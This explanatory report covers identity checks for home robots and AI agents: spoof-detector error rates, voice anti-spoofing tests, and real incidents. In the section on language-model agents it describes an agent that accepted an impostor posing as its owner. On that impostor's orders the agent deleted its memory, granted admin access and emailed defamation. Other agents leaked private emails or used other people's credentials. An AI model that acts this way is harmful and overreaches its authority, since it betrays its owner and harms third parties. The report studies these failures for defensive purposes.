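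The choice of phone mattered nearly as much as the choice of detector. In low light, detector C rejected 66% of people on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. Robots could have the same problem, because the detector's developer may never have tried it on a robot's camera.

Howard and colleagues worry that companies will respond to complaints by relaxing their thresholds. Genuine users greatly outnumber attackers, so companies face constant pressure to let people in. If a manufacturer relaxed the threshold because the robot kept rejecting its owner in a dark hallway, the robot would also become easier to fool in daylight.

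### False refusals in a household

A BPCER of 3% sounds low, but a household robot might check faces many times a day. Suppose members of the household give it 40 commands a day and it runs a spoof check on each:

40 × 0.03 = 1.2 false refusals a day

That is more than eight refusals a week. If the errors were independent, the household would have only about three days in ten without a refusal.

In low light, Howard and colleagues' multiplier changes the result as follows:

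1. The odds at 3% are 0.03 ÷ 0.97 = 0.0309.
2. Low light raises them to 0.0309 × 4.06 = 0.1255.
3. The new error rate is 0.1255 ÷ 1.1255 = 11.2%.
4. Forty commands a day then produce 40 × 0.112 = 4.5 false refusals.

If only ten of the 40 commands came in the dark, there would be about 2.0 refusals a day. With automatic capture in good light, the rate would be 5.9%, or 2.3 refusals a day. The study didn't test automatic capture in the dark, which a robot might face at night. If the two effects multiplied, even the typical detector, with a starting rate of 1.4%, would reject about 10% of genuine presentations, or four a day.

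These figures cover only the spoof check. If the face comparison also failed to match 5% of the time, the most that NIST recommends, and the two errors were independent, refusals at 3% BPCER would rise from 1.2 to 3.1 a day. A detector with a 15% BPCER, the most that iBeta often allows, would cause six refusals a day by itself.

The robot would also wrongly refuse some people more often than others. An error rate is an average over many people, so the robot might almost never refuse the homeowner but refuse her father several times a day. Trying again immediately may not help him, because the light and his face will be much the same.

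The simplest remedy is to run fewer checks. If only four of the 40 commands could do harm, and the robot checked only those, a BPCER of 3% would cause about one refusal every eight days. The robot could also switch on a lamp or move closer, then take another picture before refusing.

### From selfies to a moving robot

All these tests used people who wanted the camera to see them. The volunteers in the DHS tests took selfies. NIST's images came from a fixed camera, and each showed one cooperative person near the centre with a neutral expression. A household robot often sees a moving face from the side, and other people may be in the picture.

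It also sees the face from farther away. With the same lens, a face at two metres covers about a twenty-fifth as many pixels as at 40 centimetres. Fine details that distinguish skin from paper or silicone could disappear, and movement would blur any that remained. None of the tests measured how quickly errors increase with distance.

Distance might make the crudest attacks easier to detect, however. The detectors NIST tested all made more errors when the edges of a photograph and the hands holding it were out of view. A robot across the room would often see both, unless its software crops the camera image tightly around the face before the check.

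Selfie tests are still useful for ruling products out. A detector that rejects 44% of well-lit selfies, as detector B did on one phone, is unlikely to do better in a dim hallway. Among the better detectors, the ranking could easily change on a robot. Detectors C and G were equally good in office light, but one of them failed in the dark.

In the face-comparison part of the DHS tests, impostors of a similar demographic background to their victim succeeded ten times as often as random impostors. People in the same household are often this similar, especially sisters, or mothers and grown-up daughters. A spoof detector wouldn't stop them from impersonating each other, because their faces are real.

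### Tests of voice detectors

The best-known public test for voices is the ASVspoof challenge, which researchers have run five times. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest edition, which has one track for detectors of fake speech and another for complete systems that must also recognise the speaker. The recordings come from far more speakers than before, in more varied conditions, and some attacks are designed to confuse the detector.

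Results are usually given as an equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. Lower is better, and guessing would give 50%. The detection track uses 680,774 recordings with 16 kinds of attack that don't appear in the training data. The organisers' baseline had an EER of 29.12%, and the best entry in the challenge had 2.59%.

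Commercial detectors have since done much better. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report an EER of 0.14% for their company's detector on the same recordings. At its normal setting, it missed 302 of the 542,086 fakes and rejected 219 of the 138,688 genuine recordings. Reported EERs for four other commercial detectors range from 0.38% to 0.79%, although it isn't clear that those detectors were tested on the full set.

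At that rate of rejection, 40 commands a day would produce a false refusal about once every 16 days, which a household could easily tolerate. But the test set is now public, so developers could have known the attacks before producing these later results. The genuine speech also comes from people reading books aloud, which is different from shouting an instruction over a running tap.

A system with a low average error rate can still be weak against a particular attack. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (October 2026) presents a system with an equal error rate (EER) of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. Its EER ranged from 0.48% on the easiest attack to 7.74% on the hardest.

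Detectors may also do badly on recordings from outside the collection they were trained on. The system in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) was trained on the SpoofCeleb collection. On an error measure where lower is better, it scored 0.0375 on SpoofCeleb's test set and 0.40, more than ten times as high, on another collection, ASVspoof 5.

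The biggest gap for robots is in detecting fakes played through loudspeakers. ASVspoof 5 contains synthetic and converted speech that has passed through phone lines, Bluetooth and compression, but an attacker in a kitchen would usually play a fake aloud. On EchoFake, a collection of speech played through loudspeakers and re-recorded, earlier detectors had EERs between 37.81% and 56.23%, close to guessing. Selvarajan and colleagues report an EER less than half that of the best earlier detector, or under 19%. That is a big improvement, but the EER is still many times higher than 0.14%.

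A recording of the homeowner contains no synthetic speech, so a detector of AI-generated audio could correctly classify her voice as genuine, and the robot would then obey the recording. Detecting the replay requires a method that looks for signs of a loudspeaker, as ArrayID does.

### A robot face in front of the camera

The impostor could also be a humanoid robot, since these can now move their lips in time with speech and somebody could give one a real person's face and a cloned voice. Chen and Xu (2026), in *RoboFake*, ask whether existing methods would detect it. They ran three presentation attack detectors and six deepfake detectors on public videos of an existing robot whose face is clearly not human, rather than building one to impersonate someone.

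Deepfake detectors look for traces of digital editing, and a video of a physical robot has none. Presentation attack detectors should be better suited to the task, because they are trained to reject things like masks. Chen and Xu set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 5% of genuine faces in a standard collection of human videos. They also cropped and compressed human videos in the same way as the robot videos, to check whether the processing made faces look fake.

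The presentation attack detectors gave very different results:

| Detector | Robot frames missed, main videos | Robot frames missed, separate clip | Human frames rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniFASNet | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| AENet | 1.8% | 100% | 4.9% |
| MN3 | 81.7% | 100% | 5.5% |

MiniFASNet flagged every frame of the robot as a spoof but also rejected many real people. Its input also covers a wide area around the face, which included the robot's neck and cables, so it may have been reacting partly to those. The deepfake detectors' results varied just as much. Three flagged at least 96% of the frames in the main videos, one flagged 47%, and two fewer than 7%.

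Chen and Xu then covered everything except the face and compared the real robot with a computer-generated video of it. Three of the six deepfake detectors gave the real robot the higher fake score, although only the video was generated. Compression also reduced detection sharply, with one detector going from flagging nearly every frame to flagging a third. Chen and Xu conclude that current detectors catch the robot because it doesn't look human, an advantage that will disappear as robot faces come to look more human.

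The evidence is thin because it comes from one robot speaking three sentences and one ten-second clip. The comparison software should also reject this robot, since the robot's face doesn't resemble anybody in the house. The danger would come from a robot that looked like a particular person.

Asking a visitor to turn their head or cover part of their face might not stop a robot with a silicone face. These challenges work against live deepfakes because the generated image tends to break down, whereas a physical face stays intact. Chen and Xu expect checks for signs of life to work better, such as looking for the slight changes in skin colour as blood flows through a face, which silicone doesn't produce. They haven't tested this, because they would need video of a robot that could perform the challenges.

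## Tests of language-model agents with a false owner

Face comparison and spoof detection protect a machine only if the part that decides what to do uses their results. In many new robots, and in software agents that handle email or files, that part is a language model. A language model has no built-in identity check. It relies on what the surrounding program supplies, and it receives a claim to be the owner as ordinary text.

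### What the model receives

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a program called the gateway receives each message, which may be text, audio, an image or video. The gateway adds the chat history, the agent's skills and its permitted tools, then calls the model. The model's only information about the sender is what the sender wrote and what the gateway has written about them.

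Suppose a household robot's voice recognition software identifies the guest, and the gateway puts "Guest:" before her words. If she says "This is the homeowner, open the study", her statement conflicts with the label, and the model receives both as text. A programmer could make a conventional program use only the label, but a language model takes account of both. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models tend to judge where text comes from by how it sounds, even when its label indicates a different source.

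Chat formats make this harder because they usually have a single "user" role. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers who want a model to serve several people have to write each person's name into the text of that role.

### An impostor in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers looked for ways to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Researchers from Northeastern University and other institutions set up the agents in February 2026. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and communicated by email and on Discord. The agents could run commands and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

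Ash's owner was a researcher called Chris. On 10 February, somebody else repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. This person then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again, because the account's Discord user ID had not changed.

The impostor then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name, and this time Ash accepted them as its owner. On their orders, Ash wiped the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people. It also changed its name, gave the impostor administrative access and began preparing to shut down.

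Ash behaved differently in the new channel because the evidence it had relied on was in the first one. The first channel's history showed that the account now called "Chris" was the one Ash had already turned away. The new channel had no history, so Ash went by the display name and the tone of the messages. It apparently had no stored copy of the real Chris's user ID to compare with the impostor's. Its earlier check had worked by recognising an account it had already rejected, which is much easier than recognising an owner.

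Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them found this weakness. The weakness remained for at least nine days. On 19 February, after the two-week trial had ended, a researcher posed as Chris in the same way and gave Ash a false, defamatory story about a named person. Ash emailed it to all its contacts.

### What a permanent user ID would fix

*Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. The agent could then compare IDs in every Discord channel, and a change of display name would achieve nothing. This should have stopped the attack on Ash, but it would leave other problems:

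- The ID belongs to an account, so anyone who picks up Chris's unlocked phone has the right one.
- It works only on Discord. An email or a spoken order doesn't come with a Discord ID.
- Ash could edit its own instructions, so somebody might persuade it to replace the stored ID with theirs.
- It doesn't settle what people other than the owner may ask for.

The model might also fail to make the comparison, which is one reason some prototypes enforce checks outside the model. But ordinary software can make the same mistake as Ash. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories filed about OpenClaw between late January and mid-April 2026. About a quarter of them, 119, concerned the code that receives messages from chat platforms. The recurring cause was that this code used sender details that can change to decide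 whom to trust. Moving a check out of the model therefore helps only if the new check uses something an impostor can't simply retype.

### Obedience without impersonation

The agents often obeyed people who did not pose as their owner. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them, and carried out most of her other requests. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's email, but when the researcher asked for the emails, it supplied them without removing the number, bank details or medical information.

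These are failures of authorisation. The agents did what the researchers wanted as long as it didn't look obviously harmful, even though they had not mistaken the researchers for their owners. *Agents of Chaos* attributes this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a consistent picture of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke to them most recently, urgently or forcefully.

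Ash did give its owner's word some extra weight. When one researcher demanded that Ash leave its Discord server, Ash agreed and spent more than an hour committing to go. Chris then said that the server belonged to Ash, and it immediately decided to stay. But it gave Chris priority only once he had joined the conversation, whereas a household robot has to protect the homeowner's interests even while she is at work.

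Yang and colleagues measured how well models rank people when each person's identity is already established. They gave 26 models simulated workplaces in which every user had a job title and a level of authority. In one task, the model had to choose which of several conflicting instructions to follow. The scoring penalised both accepting wrong instructions and rejecting right ones, and scores ranged from 14.8 to 97.3 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. The best models can apply a clear ranking fairly well once something else has established who is speaking.

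Language-model agents had more trouble guarding confidential information over a long conversation in which some users falsely claimed to have permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. A child who lives with a robot could keep trying for far more than ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best balance, with 98.1 and 92.9 on the same two measures.

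### Attempts that failed

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* also resisted many attacks. One refused to pass on hidden instructions to other agents, whether they came in coded text, in an image or as fake system settings. It kept refusing through more than 14 variations of false authority markers. Another researcher couldn't persuade an agent to forge the sender of an email. Jarvis, which had readily disclosed its owner's private emails, refused to alter them.

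Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. The agents checked by messaging Andy's Discord account and were told that it was still Andy. They reached the right answer, but an impostor in control of the account would have given the same reply.

When the researcher offered other proof of identity, Doug refused, saying that the person making the claim shouldn't choose the test. That rule is sensible, but it would also have shut out the real Andy if someone had stolen his account. A robot that relies on the homeowner's phone needs some way for her to regain control if she loses the phone, and that method must not be easier for a thief to exploit than the phone itself.

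In another case, Doug warned Mira that a researcher's requests for files looked like an attempt at manipulation. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests. The researchers later found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira might well have complied again in a new session.

### Limits of the trial

OpenClaw's developers did not design it for this kind of use. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so only people who already trust one another should share an agent. For anyone else, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways and login details. A later version of *Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that the trial departed from the security recommendations and calls the set-up "homebrewed". The researchers had also removed restrictions on the tools the agents could use.

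Some of the obedience to strangers is therefore what the developers had warned about. The owner of a software agent can follow their advice by keeping strangers out of its Discord channels. The advice would be very hard to follow with a household robot, because a homeowner can't stop her guests from talking near its microphone.

The trial also doesn't show how often agents fail. The researchers were looking for examples, since one is enough to prove a weakness exists, and they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. They tested only a few agents, and the successful impersonations they describe all involved Ash. It isn't clear whether Doug and Mira, which ran on a different model, would have accepted the false Chris in a new channel.

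According to the first version of the report, Ash readily followed harmful rules in a document that a non-owner had persuaded it to adopt and could still edit. According to the corrected version, Ash refused about half the time but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded the rules.

### Models that set their own identity test

An impostor can also ask the model to confirm who they are. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested this in a study dated September 2026. A user claimed to be one of the model's developers, and all five models correctly replied that they couldn't confirm it. The user then asked each model to devise a test, mark the answers and give a verdict:

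| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to set one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Set questions, but only as a test of knowledge | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Set questions | Accepted the user as a developer |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Set questions | Accepted the user as a developer |
| Llama 3.2 | Set questions | Accepted the user as a developer |

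Abbas and Xu call this result "conversational false authentication". Three of the five models accepted the false identity, but this is not an error rate. The study doesn't report how often each model would give the same verdict if the researchers repeated the conversation.

The test fails because the model writes the questions, decides what a good answer looks like and marks it, without any outside record to check against. The answers combined public information about the models with detailed engineering explanations. A little probability shows why good answers prove so little:

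odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a developer passes ÷ chance that an impostor passes)

Suppose that one in 1,000 people who claim to be developers is telling the truth, and that 90% of real developers and 80% of well-prepared impostors pass a test of the model's questions. Passing then raises the odds that someone is a real developer only from 1:999 to about 1:888. Harder questions would help only if impostors did much worse on them than developers, and the model could tell.

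The same applies at home. A robot could ask a caller for the name of the family's dog, but a correct answer would hardly distinguish the homeowner's sister from a neighbour because so many people know it. A PIN works better because few people should know it and the robot has the correct one on record.

Abbas and Xu also found that accepting a false identity didn't lead the models to grant more access. When asked, Qwen and Mistral both said that a developer's status wouldn't change what they disclosed or which tools they allowed. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model may not do what it says it would. The evidence from Llama is a little stronger, since it refused specific requests for secrets such as passwords for other services. It did claim to see details of its own hidden settings and infrastructure, but some of these didn't match the computer it was running on.

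Ash, by contrast, gave its impostor almost everything. The most likely reason is that the chat assistants had little to hand over, whereas Ash controlled files and settings that only its own judgement protected. An agent's mistaken belief about someone's identity becomes dangerous when the surrounding software grants access based on that belief.

The belief can also cause harm later. If a robot questions a visitor, decides she is the homeowner's sister and saves "sister, verified" in its memory, the note may look like an established fact a week later. Abbas and Xu recommend that any record of a person's role include who issued it, how reliable it is and when it expires. They also recommend that nothing the model writes should be able to create or upgrade these details.

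### Stored logins without an owner's name

Even without an impostor, an agent can act for the wrong person if its memory doesn't record whom each piece of information belongs to. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied agents with a shared memory in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. When an agent worked for one user, its memory supplied somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps it needed, but agents with ordinary notes used these logins in at most 3 of 60 runs.

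In a harder version of the test, the researchers replaced one of the user's logins with another person's and presented it, without a name, as part of the user's records. Seven agents each used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs. In one run, an agent bought the correct earbuds with the other person's saved card, and AppWorld's official check counted the task as a success.

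Naming the login's owner in otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Telling agents to use only the current user's logins was less effective. It reduced misuse from 31 to 13 of 35 runs for a DeepSeek model, but only from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Naming a login's owner protects people only if the name is correct and the agent knows whom it is serving. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the login's owner, these two models used the login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs with one wording, and in 32 and 30 with another. In a smaller test with correct names, the researchers added an unverified claim that pointed to another person's account. The models, helped by the correct names to find that account, acted in it in 9 and 8 of 10 runs, compared with none without the claim. For these reasons, So and colleagues want the owner's name to come from an authenticated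 session and to supplement access controls, not replace them.

### From chat channels to a robot in a room

Text placed in a scene, such as a sign, can also redirect a robot. This differs from impersonation because the text needn't claim to come from anybody. The robot mistakes it for an order someone has given. A rule that written text has no authority can therefore prevent this mistake, but it can't stop an impostor from deceiving the robot about who is giving an order.

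All the trials with false owners took place in software, so they don't show how often a robot would make the same mistakes. But the new-channel problem could easily arise in a house. A robot might refuse an order from the guest in the kitchen, restart overnight and meet her the next morning with no memory of the refusal. The same could happen if she spoke to it in person and then sent it a message through an app. To prevent this, the robot's software would have to keep one record of each person and use it whichever channel an order came through.

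Robots also lack an exact equivalent of a Discord user ID. Two IDs either match or don't, but comparing faces or voices produces only a score. If the software turns a doubtful score into the plain label "homeowner", the model receives no sign of the doubt. It would be safer to pass on the score and how recently the robot made the comparison, and to have a separate program check whether both are good enough for the order.

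In some ways a robot can keep track of people more easily than Ash can. An impostor on Discord can open a new channel in seconds, but a guest can't pass as someone new while the robot is watching her. If the homeowner confirms her identity with her phone and then stays in view, the robot has good reason to keep treating her as the homeowner. Once it loses sight of her, it should ask for the phone again before it opens the safe.

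## What products do and what has gone wrong in use

At least one home product already uses a phone as well as a face to identify people. Apple's HomeView, a seven-inch display with a camera and a voice assistant, went on sale on 13 November 2026. Five weeks earlier, *Apple plans face and voice recognition for smart home hub* (Jadhav, 2026) described a reported plan to use face and voice recognition for personalisation and the iPhone for stronger authentication. The finished product follows that plan closely. HomeView can't move around or pick anything up, but it has to tell household members apart, as a robot would. MacRumors expects a version with a robotic arm in 2027 or 2028 (*Apple HomeView*).

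### How HomeView decides who is asking

HomeView recognises up to six people. Each needs an Apple account and must be a member of the shared home in Apple's Home app. When one of them walks up and asks about an appointment, the device does roughly the following:

1. It compares the person's face and voice with its stored profiles, without sending the images or sound to Apple.
2. It looks for that person's registered iPhone or iPad on the home Wi-Fi network and checks that someone has unlocked it recently.
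3. If both checks succeed, it shows the person's own calendar and messages. Otherwise it treats them as a guest.

HomeView requires a phone because it has only an ordinary camera and lacks Face ID, the depth-sensing system that unlocks iPhones. Miller (2026), in *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works*, quotes the writer John Gruber, who asked Apple about this. Apple's representatives told him that the company presumes a home to be a safe space, and described the phone requirement. Blake (2026), in *Apple's New HomeView Needs an iPhone 15 Pro or Newer*, points out that HomeView won't recognise residents with older iPhones because those phones don't qualify.

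The phone requirement doesn't show who is standing in front of the display. Suppose the homeowner is upstairs reading on her phone while a guest holds a photograph of her up to HomeView in the kitchen. Her phone is on the network and recently unlocked, so only the face check protects her messages. If she had taken the phone to work, the photograph would not give the guest access to them. The phone requirement therefore protects her better against someone who comes in while she is out than against the people she lives with.

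HomeView also seems to check for spoofing. *Apple HomeView Anti-Spoofing Lockout Explained* (Blake, 2026) describes behavior that Apple has not documented. According to an X user cited there, the software gives each face a liveness score, and after three suspected spoof attempts on one person's profile, that person must authenticate on their iPhone before HomeView shows their data again. If each fake had an independent 7% chance of success, the highest rate NIST recommends allowing, at least one of three tries would succeed about 20% of the time (1 − 0.93³), compared with 52% for ten tries. Apple has not published the real rate. An unexpected request to authenticate may also alert the homeowner that somebody has been trying to get in.

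A waiting period after repeated lockouts is still in development. The first lockout would carry no wait, the second a wait of one hour, the third four hours, and any later ones eight hours. The count would drop by one for every eight hours without a lockout. If the spoof check often rejects a father in a dim hallway, he could face these waits even though no one has attacked the device.

Guests and people HomeView doesn't recognise can still play music, set timers and control smart-home accessories, so Apple protects residents' information more strictly than control of the house. For lamps, this matches what most people wanted in the survey by He and colleagues. The same approach would be a poor model for a robot with arms, which can do more harm by acting physically on a stranger's orders than by reading out a resident's calendar.

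Locks need more care. It isn't clear whether HomeView lets a guest open one by voice. One lock LG designed to work with HomeView can open automatically when the homeowner approaches, with no tap, or accept a PIN. Automatic opening is convenient when her hands are full, but it omits the deliberate act that NIST wants as evidence of intent.

### App accounts, pairing and remote operators

Most home robots simply obey whoever is logged in to the manufacturer's app. The buyer creates an account in the app and pairs the robot with it over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. The account holder is the principal, and anyone who has the phone or the password can act as the account holder. Some robot vacuums also require a PIN to use the camera, because watching live video of someone's bedroom is more sensitive than starting a cleaning run.

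Smart speakers usually carry out a voice command, such as a request to play a song, without requiring proof of who is speaking. Amazon's Alexa sensibly makes an exception for unlocking doors, which requires a spoken PIN.

Humanoids add another possible principal, the remote operator. When the robot company 1X opened orders for its NEO home humanoid in October 2025, it offered to have a trained employee, with the owner's agreement, guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do by itself. The owner then has to trust the company's checks on its staff, because the operator's orders reach the robot through the company's system and the owner can't verify who is giving them.

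*The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Figure AI began early testing in real homes of its Figure 03 humanoid, which responds to commands in ordinary language. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells its R1 humanoid for $4,900. These facts don't show how either robot decides whose commands to follow, and manufacturers tend to advertise how naturally people can talk to a robot more than how it limits who may do so.

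### Ecovacs and the PIN that the robot didn't check

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several US cities. Australia's ABC News investigated the cases that October and spoke to a man in Minnesota whose vacuum had shouted racial slurs through its speaker. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats, treats the episode as an early sign of what hijacked robots could do.

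Ecovacs told ABC News that the intruders had probably logged in with reused passwords leaked from other services. That would explain how they got into the accounts but not how they got past the camera's PIN. Two security researchers had already described a likely way around it at a conference in December 2023. Only the app checked the PIN, not the robot or the company's server, so someone who could bypass the app's check didn't need the PIN.

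Ecovacs said it had fixed the PIN flaw, but one of the researchers considered the fix insufficient. The company promised owners of the model a further update in November 2024 and told customers to change their passwords.

The PIN check was in the wrong place. A PIN is a good authentication factor, and nothing suggests that these owners chose bad ones or gave them away. A robot maker could make the same mistake with a stronger method, for example by fitting an excellent face detector and then letting the phone app report whether the face had matched.

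### Unitree's shared keys

Some Unitree robots had a security flaw in the set-up process, in which a new owner uses Bluetooth to connect the robot to Wi-Fi. The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids, according to Recorded Future, which draws on the original research and *IEEE Spectrum*'s reporting. Someone within radio range could take full control of a robot, which could then spread the attack to others nearby.

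Part of the cause was that Unitree had built the same cryptographic keys into its robots. A key proves something about its holder only if few people have it, and anyone who extracted these keys from one robot had them for the others. Unitree said in late September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would roll them out.

The Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, had an undocumented remote-access service. Recorded Future cites an Axios report that outsiders could find these robots around the world and watch the live camera of any that were online, without logging in. Outsiders could also control the robot if its owner had kept the default password. Unitree said it had shut the service down.

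Researchers also found that the G1 sent sensor data and information about its own state to outside servers every five minutes without the operator's knowledge. A robot that sends out data about a household without telling the owner is serving somebody besides the owner, even if it doesn't obey them. Checking users' identities doesn't prevent this, because no impostor is involved.

### The Shanghai demonstration

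In December 2025, researchers took over robots in front of an audience at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* describes flaws that let them take full control by voice or over a wireless link. One hijacked robot then used short-range radio to infect another that was not connected to any network, so switching off the second robot's Wi-Fi would not have protected it.

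The researchers seem to have used speech to reach a flaw in the robot's software, much as an attacker might use a web form to reach a flaw in a website. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they imitated anybody, although the headline makes it look as if a stranger's voice passed for the homeowner's. A better voiceprint might have helped if the robot had ignored unknown speakers before processing what they said, but fixing the software would have helped more. It isn't clear whether the manufacturer has since done so.

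Like the trial of the OpenClaw agents, the demonstration gives no indication of how often such attacks happen in ordinary use.

### Meta's support assistant

The largest documented case involved Meta's AI support assistant, software that helps people who have lost access to their Instagram accounts. Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, outsiders used it to reset the passwords of accounts that weren't theirs. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* links the method to takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force and the cosmetics chain Sephora. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the first two accounts briefly displayed pro-Iranian images.

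In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, Meta said that the assistant worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address a person supplied was the one on record for the account. As a result, the system sent the reset link to the address supplied. Early reports had described hackers tricking a chatbot.

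Meta has an interest in an explanation that clears its AI model, and a video described by Krebs on Security shows the assistant agreeing to attach a new email address. Both accounts could be true if the assistant could only pass requests on to other software, which should have refused them. Either way, the people asking did not need convincing false proof of identity. They only had to show that they could read mail at an address they had chosen, which nearly anyone can do. The chat models that set their own identity tests made a similar mistake, because they too had no outside record to check the answers against.

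Estimates of the breach's size differ. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports 20,225 people affected, based on a notice Meta filed in Maine, while Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure. In a letter to Nebraska, Meta listed 37 people in the state and described that number as an upper bound because some of them may have reset their own passwords.

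Meta turned off the tool on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding links and required a security check for the affected accounts. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, adds that the company had fixed the bug.

Accounts with two-factor login were much safer. Meta said in its letter that an intruder who had reset the password still couldn't log in to them, and the hackers who released the video also said their method failed on such accounts. Meta and the hackers had little reason to agree, so their agreement is some of the better evidence from real use that a second factor helps. It helped only because the assistant couldn't reset it in the same conversation as the password.

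### What the causes have in common

In some of these cases, the attacker passed for a particular person. In others, the machine had no identity check, or a software flaw let the attacker bypass the check.

| Cause | Case | What the attacker relied on |
|---|---|---|
| A person was impersonated | Ecovacs accounts, 2024 | Owners' own leaked passwords, according to the company |
| No identity check existed | Unitree Go1 cameras, reported in 2025 | Live pictures available without a login |
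| A flaw went round the check | Ecovacs camera PIN, 2023–24 | A PIN that only the app checked |
| A flaw went round the check | Unitree Bluetooth set-up, 2025 | Keys shared across robots |
| A flaw went round the check | Shanghai demonstration, 2025 | Software flaws that voice or radio could reach |
| A flaw went round the check | Meta support assistant, 2026 | An email address that nobody compared with the record |

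Some of these cases could go in another row. The people who used Meta's assistant were also impostors, since they pretended to own the accounts, but the missing comparison mattered more than how well they pretended. If the Shanghai robots accepted speech from anyone, that case belongs partly under "no identity check".

None of these cases, including the doubtful ones, is known to have involved a false face or a cloned voice, so better spoof detection would probably not have prevented any of them. A manufacturer with a limited budget would have done more good by checking the PIN on the robot, giving each robot its own key and comparing an email address with the one on file. These measures are old and fairly cheap. An attacker has little reason to pay $2,000 for a mask while a shared key works, but once manufacturers have taken these measures, attackers may turn to the face and voice attacks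 already demonstrated in laboratories.

The six rows can't show how common each cause is, though, because some kinds of failure are far more likely to become public. A security researcher can buy a robot, find a flaw, demonstrate it to a journalist and get credit for the discovery. But if a teenager unlocks his mother's phone and uses it to send the robot for her car keys, the log records an ordinary order from the homeowner. She may never find out, and if she does, she is unlikely to report it publicly.

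Suppose that in one year there were 1,000 impersonations inside households and ten software flaws. If the public heard about one in 500 impersonations and eight of the ten flaws, the published record would contain two impersonations and eight flaws. A reader would conclude that flaws were four times as common as impersonations, when impersonations were a hundred times as common as flaws.

The known cases show the same effect. The Ecovacs intruders drew attention by shouting, and someone who watched quietly through the camera might have gone unnoticed. At Meta, outsiders used the bug for about six weeks, and the company discovered it on 31 May, the day word of the method began to spread on Telegram. The number of people affected is public largely because US states require companies to report breaches of personal data. Companies may not have to report a robot that opens a door for the wrong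 person.

Another reason for the lack of faked faces is that few robots on sale use a face or a voice to decide who may give dangerous orders, so attackers have had few chances to fake one. HomeView and similar products will give them more chances.

### What the law asks of manufacturers

Several laws now require some kind of user authentication in connected products, including home robots. Most began as a response to cameras and routers that shipped with the same password.

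| Law | Date of effect | What it asks about authentication |
|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law (SB 327) | 1 January 2020 | For devices that people can log in to from outside the home network, a password unique to each device, or a new login before first use |
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | Passwords that are unique to each product or set by the user |
| EU Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity rules | 1 August 2025 | Protection of networks and personal data, with access control covered in the supporting standard |
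| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 for most duties | Protection from unauthorised access, by means such as authentication |

A manufacturer that follows EN 18031, the standard supporting the EU's radio rules, can normally presume that its product complies, but the European Commission made an exception for products that let the user go without a password. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. This should make the public record somewhat less dependent on researchers and on attackers who reveal themselves.

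The password rules would help with a case like the Go1's default login, but they don't clearly cover a cryptographic key shared by many robots or a PIN that the robot never checks. The Cyber Resilience Act's broader wording fits both of those cases better.

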